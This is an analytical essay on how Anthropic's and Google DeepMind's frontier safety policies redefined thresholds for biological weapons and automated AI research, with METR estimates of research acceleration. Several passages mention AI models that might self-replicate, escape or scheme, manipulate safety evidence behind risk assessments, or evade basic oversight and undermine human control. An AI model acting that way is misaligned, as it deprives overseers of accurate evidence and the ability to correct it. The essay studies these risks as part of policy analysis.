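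When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it also reviewed what the earlier policy had achieved. It said the ASL-3 requirement had led it to build better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

The thresholds had not led to the agreement about danger that Anthropic hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose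 of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a fuller defence on the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), giving his own views. He had worked with METR on the original idea, and he wrote that he had never expected the main effect of such policies to be one company pausing alone. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards, give governments tested rules to adopt and create agreement about the risks. His earlier writing had suggested escape clauses in case less careful developers rushed ahead.

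Karnofsky's main practical objection concerned ASL-4, which people generally understood to mean protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely.

He found that the distant target did not create urgency. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to meet the requirements that followed. Even the ASL-3 security standard had caused confusion, since some people thought it covered technical employees with authorized access to the weights and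 others did not. He concluded that a commitment works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

### Whether the promise was worth keeping

Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic should have kept the commitment, but many thought it had broken a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several such exchanges. In one, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." Hubinger later replied that he had meant the policy made the limits clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

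Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but the 2023 text described most future updates as incremental, and readers had little reason to expect an update to remove the pause. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have taken the policy as binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people who made important decisions because of it.

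Habryka nevertheless called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held accountable. Mowshowitz also preferred that Anthropic withdraw the policy openly rather than quietly breach it later. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

His most specific objection is that version 3.0 goes further than the collective-action argument requires. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent protection or was about to. Under version 3.0, it can do so for some thresholds even if it crosses them first. Appendix A restricts Anthropic if it has a clear lead in automating AI research, but no such rule applies to biological weapons. If the problem was careless competitors, Anthropic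 could have kept the requirement for cases where no such competitor was close to the threshold.

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more favorably. They considered three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it formally but use the exception when necessary, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because of what Anthropic would have given up, and they doubted that admitting to high risk in a report would have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without publishing similar reports.

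A promise to pause that Anthropic would certainly break gives no protection when the decision comes, but it can improve safeguards before then, as ASL-3 shows. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy, so the requirement led to better safeguards before anyone knew whether the company would really have paused. The threat of a pause did not have to be certain to have this effect. If managers think there is a one-in-five chance that late safeguards will stop a major release, they have a strong reason to finish them on time.

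This pressure depends on an achievable target, and the evidence that ASL-4 was out of reach is mixed. To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cited RAND's view that its level 5 is "currently not possible." But according to Williams and Freund, the ASL-4 security standard corresponded to level 4. Level 5 was still relevant because Anthropic had said it might need more than ASL-4 for the most advanced research systems, but the next step did not require it. Karnofsky's two-year estimate is better evidence, though he wanted the change.

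The Roadmap is supposed to supply the missing pressure. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Neither goal tested whether the company would accept a serious commercial cost to meet one. If Anthropic misses a harder goal, it has to report the failure, whereas the old policy would have required it to stop.

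Anthropic could have kept more of that pressure without promising to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund suggested setting minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals and requiring board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have kept the pause as the default and let the board and the trust waive it if they gave their reasons publicly. It would still have been tempted to understate the risk, but it would have had to justify each decision to go ahead without the safeguards it had once considered necessary.

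## Anthropic: how the biological-weapons and automated-research thresholds were redefined

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds while also loosening what it must do after a model crosses one. The threshold for novices making known biological or chemical weapons has changed little since 2024. The thresholds for expert weapon-makers and for automated AI research have changed repeatedly, and several revisions brought some models under the policy while exempting others. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, although the latest revision had made that threshold harder to meet.

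### Biological and chemical weapons

The table gives a few words from each version and compares its coverage with that of the version before.

| Version | Key words | Models newly inside | Models newly outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack" | First version | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Those that help novices make weapons too weak to cause a catastrophe | Those that help only experts |
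| 2.1, March 2025 | "moderately resourced state programs" | Those that greatly help expert teams | None |
| 3.0, February 2026, known weapons | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None | Those that help only with nuclear, radiological or less harmful weapons |
| 3.0, February 2026, novel weapons | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Those that help expert teams outside governments | Those that only speed up work on known weapons, or help design new ones no worse than COVID-19 |
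| 3.3, May 2026, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Those that replace a top specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Those that help substantially but cannot replace the specialist |

The 2023 wording covered any model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks. It did not specify the attacker, so it could include a model that made an attack cheaper for experts as well as one that taught beginners.

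Version 2.0 specified the attacker as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this threshold under the name CBRN-3 and described the comparison behind it. Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but no specialized expertise. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, so it kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

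Version 2.2 also contained two slightly different definitions. In the main table, the model had to help novices "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. The appendix, which Anthropic presented as the full version, used "obtaining, producing, or deploying." A model that could help a student produce a weapon but not deploy it would meet the appendix definition but arguably not the table's. Version 3.0 kept only the narrower wording, with "and."

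Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) again covered help to experts, adding a threshold called CBRN-4 for models that substantially improve a state's weapons program. Anthropic's working definition was a model that lets a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A model could qualify by designing a novel weapon, greatly speeding up existing processes, or removing technical barriers, so one that helped a government produce a known agent much faster would have counted.

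Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that case. The weapon now had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19, but the attackers no longer had to be governments. The new text referred to "threat actors" in general and gave expert-backed teams as an example.

The comparison with COVID-19 set a very high minimum. Governments have reported about seven million deaths from the disease, and the true toll is probably much higher, whereas the examples of catastrophe in Anthropic's 2023 policy began at thousands of deaths. A model that helps experts design a new pathogen capable of killing 100,000 people could enable a catastrophe by the 2023 standard without reaching the novel-weapons threshold. It would also not reach the known-weapons threshold if people with only basic training could not use its help. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar gap for novel but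 fairly weak pathogens.

In version 3.3, Anthropic lowered the minimum harm and raised the required ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has the same wording, covers weapons whose consequences could be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19." To meet the threshold, a model must now let a well-resourced team carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to deploying it, when the team would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and there are hundreds of such specialists worldwide. The footnotes define "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so newer models from competitors do not make the threshold harder to meet.

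Two invented models show how the revision works in both directions:

| Hypothetical model | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an expert team significant help with a pathogen far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a top specialist for the hardest step | Inside | Outside |
| Replaces the specialist at every stage, but only for a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19 | Outside | Inside |

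Models will probably take longer to reach the new threshold. A model that improves gradually would normally become a significant help to experts well before it could replace the best of them. The lower harm requirement would offset this only if a pathogen like COVID-19 were much easier to design than a far worse one.

Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern." That is sensible if scarce expertise is what stops such attacks, because help with tasks that a capable team could already do would add little danger. But the revision also shortens the warning, since under version 3.0 substantial but incomplete help was enough to cross the threshold.

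### Claude models near the biological thresholds

Two months after adding the threshold for state programs, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. According to the technology site gentic.news, it did so while unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for novices. The policy then in force required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it.

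By 2026 there was less doubt that models could help novices. Anthropic now calls the two thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1. It could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time.

Version 3.3 took effect on May 26, 2026. Two weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released its next major model in two forms (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved organizations. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 under the version 3.3 wording and concluded that it met CB-1 but not CB-2. It is unclear from this result whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the version 3.0 threshold, which required only significant help.

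The question had limited practical effect because Anthropic applied protections for both thresholds anyway. gentic.news still faulted the method because convincing evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is hard to obtain, so verdicts lean toward "not crossed." It suggested adding intermediate warning levels so that weaker evidence could count in favor of caution.

The same issue arose in September, when Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, but held this view "with some uncertainty." It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Under version 2.2, enough uncertainty would have required Anthropic to treat Mythos 5.1 as over the threshold. The current policy requires Anthropic to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold.

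### From self-replication to faster research

Anthropic's other main threshold originally concerned the risk that a model might copy itself and keep running without human help. It now concerns how quickly AI speeds up its own development.

| Version | Key words | Models newly inside | Models newly outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "low-level autonomous capabilities" | First version | First version |
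| 2.0, October 2024 | "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" or "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Those that can automate or greatly speed up AI research | Those that can replicate themselves but not do this |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two phrases, as separate thresholds | None | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | None clearly | Those that can replace a junior researcher without doubling progress |
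| 3.1, April 2026 | "fully substitute for our entire set" of research staff, or "double the rate of progress" | Those that can replace all research staff, or double a pace that would otherwise have slowed | Those that double researchers' productivity but not progress |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "the fastest rate of extended progress" | None | Those that only make up for a slowdown |

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs that a model could replicate itself autonomously would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. By October 2024, it had concluded that replication ability at the level it first considered did not require ASL-3 protection. It turned the trigger into a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight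 hours. At the checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place, publish an update, and begin testing for the full research threshold.

Anthropic had already changed its tests in this direction in its last round of evaluations under the old policy, when it replaced the specified autonomy tasks with others that it thought better measured two to eight hours of expert work. It later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment before such a change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum commentary, objected more broadly that the 2023 policy had been about "containment," which includes stopping a model from stealing its own weights, while the 2024 policy was only about security. According to the commentary, the new text mentioned replication in passing but otherwise did not address models that escape or scheme.

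The AI research threshold, also new in 2024, addressed the danger that AI could improve faster than Anthropic could evaluate it. In March 2025 Anthropic split it in two. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The upper threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development, and it required at least ASL-4 security. Together the two thresholds covered the same models as the original, but the ability that a model would probably reach first now required less security.

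Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level researcher criterion. A model that could do that job without doubling the pace of progress no longer met the research threshold, though it might meet the new, separate threshold for models able to sabotage important work.

The version 3.0 wording was also ambiguous. "Compress two years" of progress into one could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to do. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified overall progress. It also replaced the baseline, which had been the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, with an estimate of how fast AI would be improving without significant help from AI. Anthropic said on its website that this did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" that brought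 the threshold closer to what it had intended.

### The current test

Anthropic can meet the current threshold either through full substitution or through dramatic acceleration.

Full substitution means Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5." If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would count, but models that cost $10 billion would not. Models that could replace only nine-tenths of the staff would not count at any price.

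For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. Since July, the rate has had to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" lead to it.

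A footnote gives an example of doubling. If developers use 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the "effective scaleup" is 9-fold, equivalent to training the model with 9 times the computing power and the old algorithms. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so the required scaleup is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not 18-fold.

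In its 2025 policy, Anthropic did the same calculation with different inputs. It estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training added a factor of 3. The product is about 35 a year, and 35 squared is 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Both 1,000 and 81 stand for two years of progress in one, so the drop between them does not mean that the threshold became easier to reach. The 9-fold year behind the 81 is only an example, but the baseline matters a great deal. If the fastest sustained pace without AI's help had been 12-fold a year, Anthropic would need to see 144-fold progress instead of 81-fold.

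According to the footnote, doubling researchers' productivity is also not the same as doubling progress. Suppose a researcher spends four hours designing each experiment and four hours writing the code for it. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, each experiment takes 4.4 hours instead of 8, so the researcher completes about 1.8 times as many. Even instant coding would only double the number. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a similar point in a discussion of Anthropic's productivity figures, saying that faster coding can achieve only so much if other work is a strict bottleneck. Extra experiments may also be less valuable than the first ones, and they need computing power that may not be available.

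### When the pace stays constant

The April wording left open whether AI progress would cross the threshold if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that AI improved no faster than before. In July Anthropic also decided that this would not cross the threshold, even if progress was "dramatically faster than it would be" without the tools.

The difference can be large. For example, AI could be improving 9-fold a year when chips and electricity become scarce and researchers use up the easier ideas. Progress from everything except AI tools might then fall to half its previous speed, while AI tools take on enough of the research to keep the total at 9-fold a year.

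| Year | Scaleup without AI tools | Actual scaleup | Speed compared with no AI tools | Doubled under the April wording? | Doubled under the July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 9-fold | The same | No | No |
| 2 | 3-fold | 9-fold | 2 times as fast | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.7-fold | 9-fold | 4 times as fast | Yes | No |

A 3-fold year is half as fast as a 9-fold year because it takes two 3-fold years to reach 9-fold. By the third year, Anthropic would need four years without AI tools to make the progress it actually makes in one, so AI is responsible for three-quarters of all progress. Under the April wording, Anthropic would have met the doubling condition in year 2. Under the July wording, it must also double the fastest pace it sustained without AI, to 81-fold a year, and it is no closer to that than in year 1.

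Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement," in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. If a slowdown from other causes keeps canceling the gains from AI, there may be a strong argument that progress will continue at the same pace. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had been hard to define in practice. One advantage of the July wording is that it includes a rate Anthropic has observed, whereas Anthropic can only estimate how fast it would have moved without AI.

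The objection is that automated research carries dangers other than speed. The safeguards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at this threshold include strict controls on employees with privileged access. They also include unusually careful checking of safety evidence, since AI systems "might be responsible for much of the research" behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. In year 3 of the example, AI would be doing most of the research, so these concerns would apply fully even though the pace had not changed. The separate threshold for misaligned models would address some of them, because it depends on how much a company relies on its AI systems and what those systems can access, but it does not cover a malicious employee who uses a powerful internal model.

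The balance in the example also cannot last if AI's contribution keeps growing. By year 3, progress from other sources has fallen to a quarter of its original amount, and it cannot fall below zero. Once AI's contribution has grown by another third, no other progress is left to lose, and any further growth accelerates the total. Anthropic could still act early, because the threshold includes a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. But it would need to recognize that the offset was running out, and the unchanged pace would give it little reason to check. Full substitution is another safeguard, because it applies whatever the pace.

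### Claude models near the research threshold

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 replaced the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like," because it had come to rely on staff judgment. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5. METR (2026) later objected that Anthropic had overlooked large accelerations short of full automation when it argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 was low.

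Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, when Anthropic's models were much closer to doubling the pace of research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. Anthropic thought that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace.

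The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company considered this more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

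Anthropic reached a milder conclusion about its next release, Mythos 5.1. In the September system card, it judged that the model was much less capable than its human researchers and engineers and was speeding up research in line with existing trends.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80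 percent of the acceleration.

In the footnote's example, progress at 1.9 times the normal rate would turn a 9-fold annual gain into a 65-fold one, short of the required 81-fold. The confidence interval would run from 27-fold to 470-fold, so the measurement is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had passed the threshold. When METR included models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times normal. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

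METR's finding also suggests that Anthropic's pace of progress was not constant. METR compared recent progress with an earlier period that it had measured, and the pace had risen. The July ruling may therefore have made less difference to the outcome than it does in the numerical example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had "already been crossed."

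Anthropic agreed within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), an amendment filed on November 10 announced that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on its observations of current models. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts.

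A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner pointed out that this conclusion is compatible with the later statement, because it concerns a single model and the later statement concerns the company's expected progress. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

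They leave it unclear what Anthropic must now do. Under the current policy, the rules on delaying for competitors and on mandatory external review depend on having a "highly capable" model, one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic has met the threshold as a company but does not consider its newest released model to be over it. The rules on competitors also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop," so they may apply before such a model exists. The external review requirement begins only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model.

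## Google DeepMind: a multiplier removed and earlier levels added

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, once gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example in its research threshold. It deleted the figure in September 2025 and did not mention the deletion when it announced the revision. Anthropic's research threshold calls for the same doubling, so when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, outsiders had a figure to compare with the announcement. Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, added earlier warning levels and a higher security standard.

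### Danger without a death count

None of the four versions of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which dates from May 2024, specifies a death toll or a monetary amount of damage. Google instead uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which it now defines as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the smallest set of abilities the model would need. In a report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said the harm could be economic, physical, psychological or societal. It focused on the areas that its internal experts judged "least remote."

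The table shows how the areas and their thresholds changed.

| Area | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological only: help to non-experts with known threats, or to experts with novel ones | CBRN: help to people with few resources | CBRN: help to people with low to medium resources | The same, plus an earlier level |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on weakly defended targets, or lets amateurs carry out severe ones | Drastically cuts the cost of attacks on weakly defended targets, or cuts the cost of high-impact ones tenfold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | The same |
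| AI research | Speeds it up, with 3X as an example, or automates it | Speeds it up, with 2x as an example, or automates it | Speeds it up, with no figure, or automates a team's work | The same |
| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory level | The same |
| Loss of control | A model that can pay for and run copies of itself | Two exploratory levels for deceptive models | The same two levels, as illustrations | One earlier level, with duties attached |

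The 2024 thresholds mostly described abilities, such as enabling a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. Since version 3.0, the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds have instead required "additional expected harm at severe scale." Testers must therefore judge how much harm an ability would cause, and Google has not published a figure for "severe."

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0, recommended a level of security for each misuse threshold, which the first version had not done. It also dropped two thresholds, one for advanced risk from self-copying models and one for expert biology. Google explained in a footnote that its new section on deceptive models covered most of the self-copying risk, but it gave no such explanation for the biology threshold. The new weapons threshold classed attackers by their resources, so a well-funded team of specialists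 working on a novel pathogen was no longer covered.

In version 1.0, Google also aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, it replaced this schedule with an intention to test them "regularly."

The example in the research threshold changed from 3X to 2x in the same revision. The lower figure may not be a stricter standard, because the first figure referred to progress in algorithms and the second to AI progress as a whole. In the example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithms each contribute a factor of 3, for 9-fold progress in a year. If algorithms improved three times as fast and computing power grew as before, algorithms would contribute a factor of 27 and computing power a factor of 3, for 81-fold progress. That is double the normal pace, so 3X and 2x could describe the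 same threshold. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.0, doesn't mention the change.

### The September 2025 revision

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, loosened some commitments and tightened others.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Research threshold | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Has been used" to speed it up substantially "from historical rates" |
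| Oversight | Names three councils as examples of who approves response plans | An "appropriate governance function" reviews safety cases |
| Safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated" |
| Other companies' models | Could affect the recommended security | Can also count in favor of releasing a model |
| Pausing | A response plan may put release or development on hold | No such sentence |
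| Releases that need an approved safety case | General public releases | All external releases, and large-scale internal use of models that reach a research threshold |
| Rivals' adoption of similar rules | Google's own adoption "may depend" on it | No such condition |

The change in oversight is smaller than it looks. Version 2.0 already left the approval of safety cases to an unnamed "corporate governance body." The councils it named, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, approved the response plans that Google writes when a model reaches an alert threshold, which signals that the model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. Version 3.0 has no approval step for these plans, and outsiders can no longer tell which group is responsible, but it added a yearly assessment of whether Google is following the framework.

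Google had already weakened its language on pausing. In 2024 it wrote that if safeguards were not ready, it "would" put release or development on hold or take extra steps, such as more precise tests. By version 2.0 it wrote only that a response plan "may" involve a hold. Under version 3.0 Google still can't release a model at a CCL until it judges the safety case adequate, so the commitment to pause has weakened mainly for development. Safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment, not further development," which leaves security as the condition for continuing to train.

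Version 3.0 also changed the reasoning behind the provision on marginal risk. Under version 2.0, Google could lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks," because their record was evidence that the capability was less dangerous than Google had feared. Under version 3.0, Google can do so if comparable public models have weaker security, even if those models have caused harm, because stronger protection at Google would then achieve little.

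Google extended the same reasoning to releases. If another company's public model has reached the same misuse threshold with less effective safeguards, Google may take into account that its own release is "less likely to materially increase risk." For example, Google might consider safeguards that stop 70 percent of harmful requests inadequate if its model were the only one of its kind, but acceptable if attackers could instead use a rival model whose safeguards stop only half. The threshold would stay the same, because Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce when a rival's weaker safeguards have affected its decision.

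Google added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, but still attaches a recommended security level and a review before release. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides neither for persuasion.

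*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the announcement of the update, describes the manipulation threshold and the new reviews of internal use. It does not mention the marginal-risk provision, the missing councils, the optional updates or the deleted figure. It discusses the research thresholds and the new protocols for them, but not the change in their wording. Its only statement about definitions is general: "We've sharpened our CCL definitions" to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. The framework itself lists its earlier versions but has no changelog.

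"Sharpened" fairly describes some of Google's edits. Google dropped the threshold for cheap attacks on weakly defended organizations, which are rarely catastrophic, and widened the weapons threshold to include attackers with moderate resources. But the word does not fit the edits to the research threshold, which removed its only figure and its only dates, or to the remaining cyber threshold, which removed its tenfold cost reduction.

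### Checking a growth figure

The deletion removed a number that readers could compare with Google's reported progress. Suppose Google reports that its AI progress, measured as growth in effective computing power, was 16-fold in the past year, and that the yearly average from 2020 to 2024 was 4-fold. Since 4 × 4 is 16, Google would have made two years of progress in one. Using the example in version 2.0, anyone could conclude that the model responsible had reached the threshold if AI had caused the acceleration.

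Under version 3.0 the same report would settle nothing, because the answer depends on which years count as history.

| Years used as the baseline | Invented yearly progress in those years | Speed of a 16-fold year by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2024 | 2-fold | 4 times as fast |
| 2020–2024 | 4-fold | 2 times as fast |
| 2023–2025 | 8-fold | 1.3 times as fast |

Google could defend any of these baselines, and it could also decide how large an acceleration is "substantial." If it kept adding recent years to the baseline, each year of fast progress would raise the baseline and make similar progress the next year seem less unusual.

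The old threshold was less exact than this example suggests. The "e.g." made 2x an illustration rather than a limit, and Google had not specified how to measure AI progress. Outsiders would also have needed figures that companies rarely publish. Even with inside access, METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only roughly, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But readers could compare METR's central estimate of about 2 with the doubling specified in Anthropic's policy. If METR made the same estimate for Google, readers would have no published figure to compare it with.

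Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," although some parts of the work were becoming automated. Under version 2.0, readers could have asked whether "no significant acceleration" meant less than 2x, but the current wording has no multiplier to compare the finding with.

### Earlier levels and stronger security

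Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) took effect on April 17 and did not change the research thresholds. Its main addition is Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for models that may pose a risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Under version 3.0, Google treated any model below every CCL as an acceptable risk. Now a model that reaches only a TCL must also have safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, which a governance body must accept before release. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case.

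One of the two TCLs, for CBRN, covers the same attackers as the CCL above it but smaller attacks. Google doesn't say where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, so a chemical attack that killed 80 people could fall on either side. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member at GovAI, called the new levels good practice that other companies should consider, but asked Google to explain this boundary.

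The other TCL is for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control." Version 3.0 used nearly the same words to define an illustrative level, with no criteria for acceptable risk. Google must now periodically assess the risk from such a model, including from internal use, and apply safeguards such as monitoring its written reasoning if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. The GovAI reviewer thought this might be the most important of the new levels to get right, and found it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

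Google also raised the recommended security for its weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds from level 2 on RAND's scale to a new "Security Level 2+." The higher level is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Its suggested measures include a dedicated team for insider threats, background checks, a search of training data for signs of tampering and round-the-clock incident response. Anthropic, by contrast, had removed insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. Google's levels are still recommendations, and it can accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because the protection matches what other companies apply to similar models.

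Under version 3.0, Google would accept a model's risk "if, for example," certain conditions were met. Version 3.1 strengthens this by deleting "for example," which turns the examples into requirements, though the exceptions on security remain.

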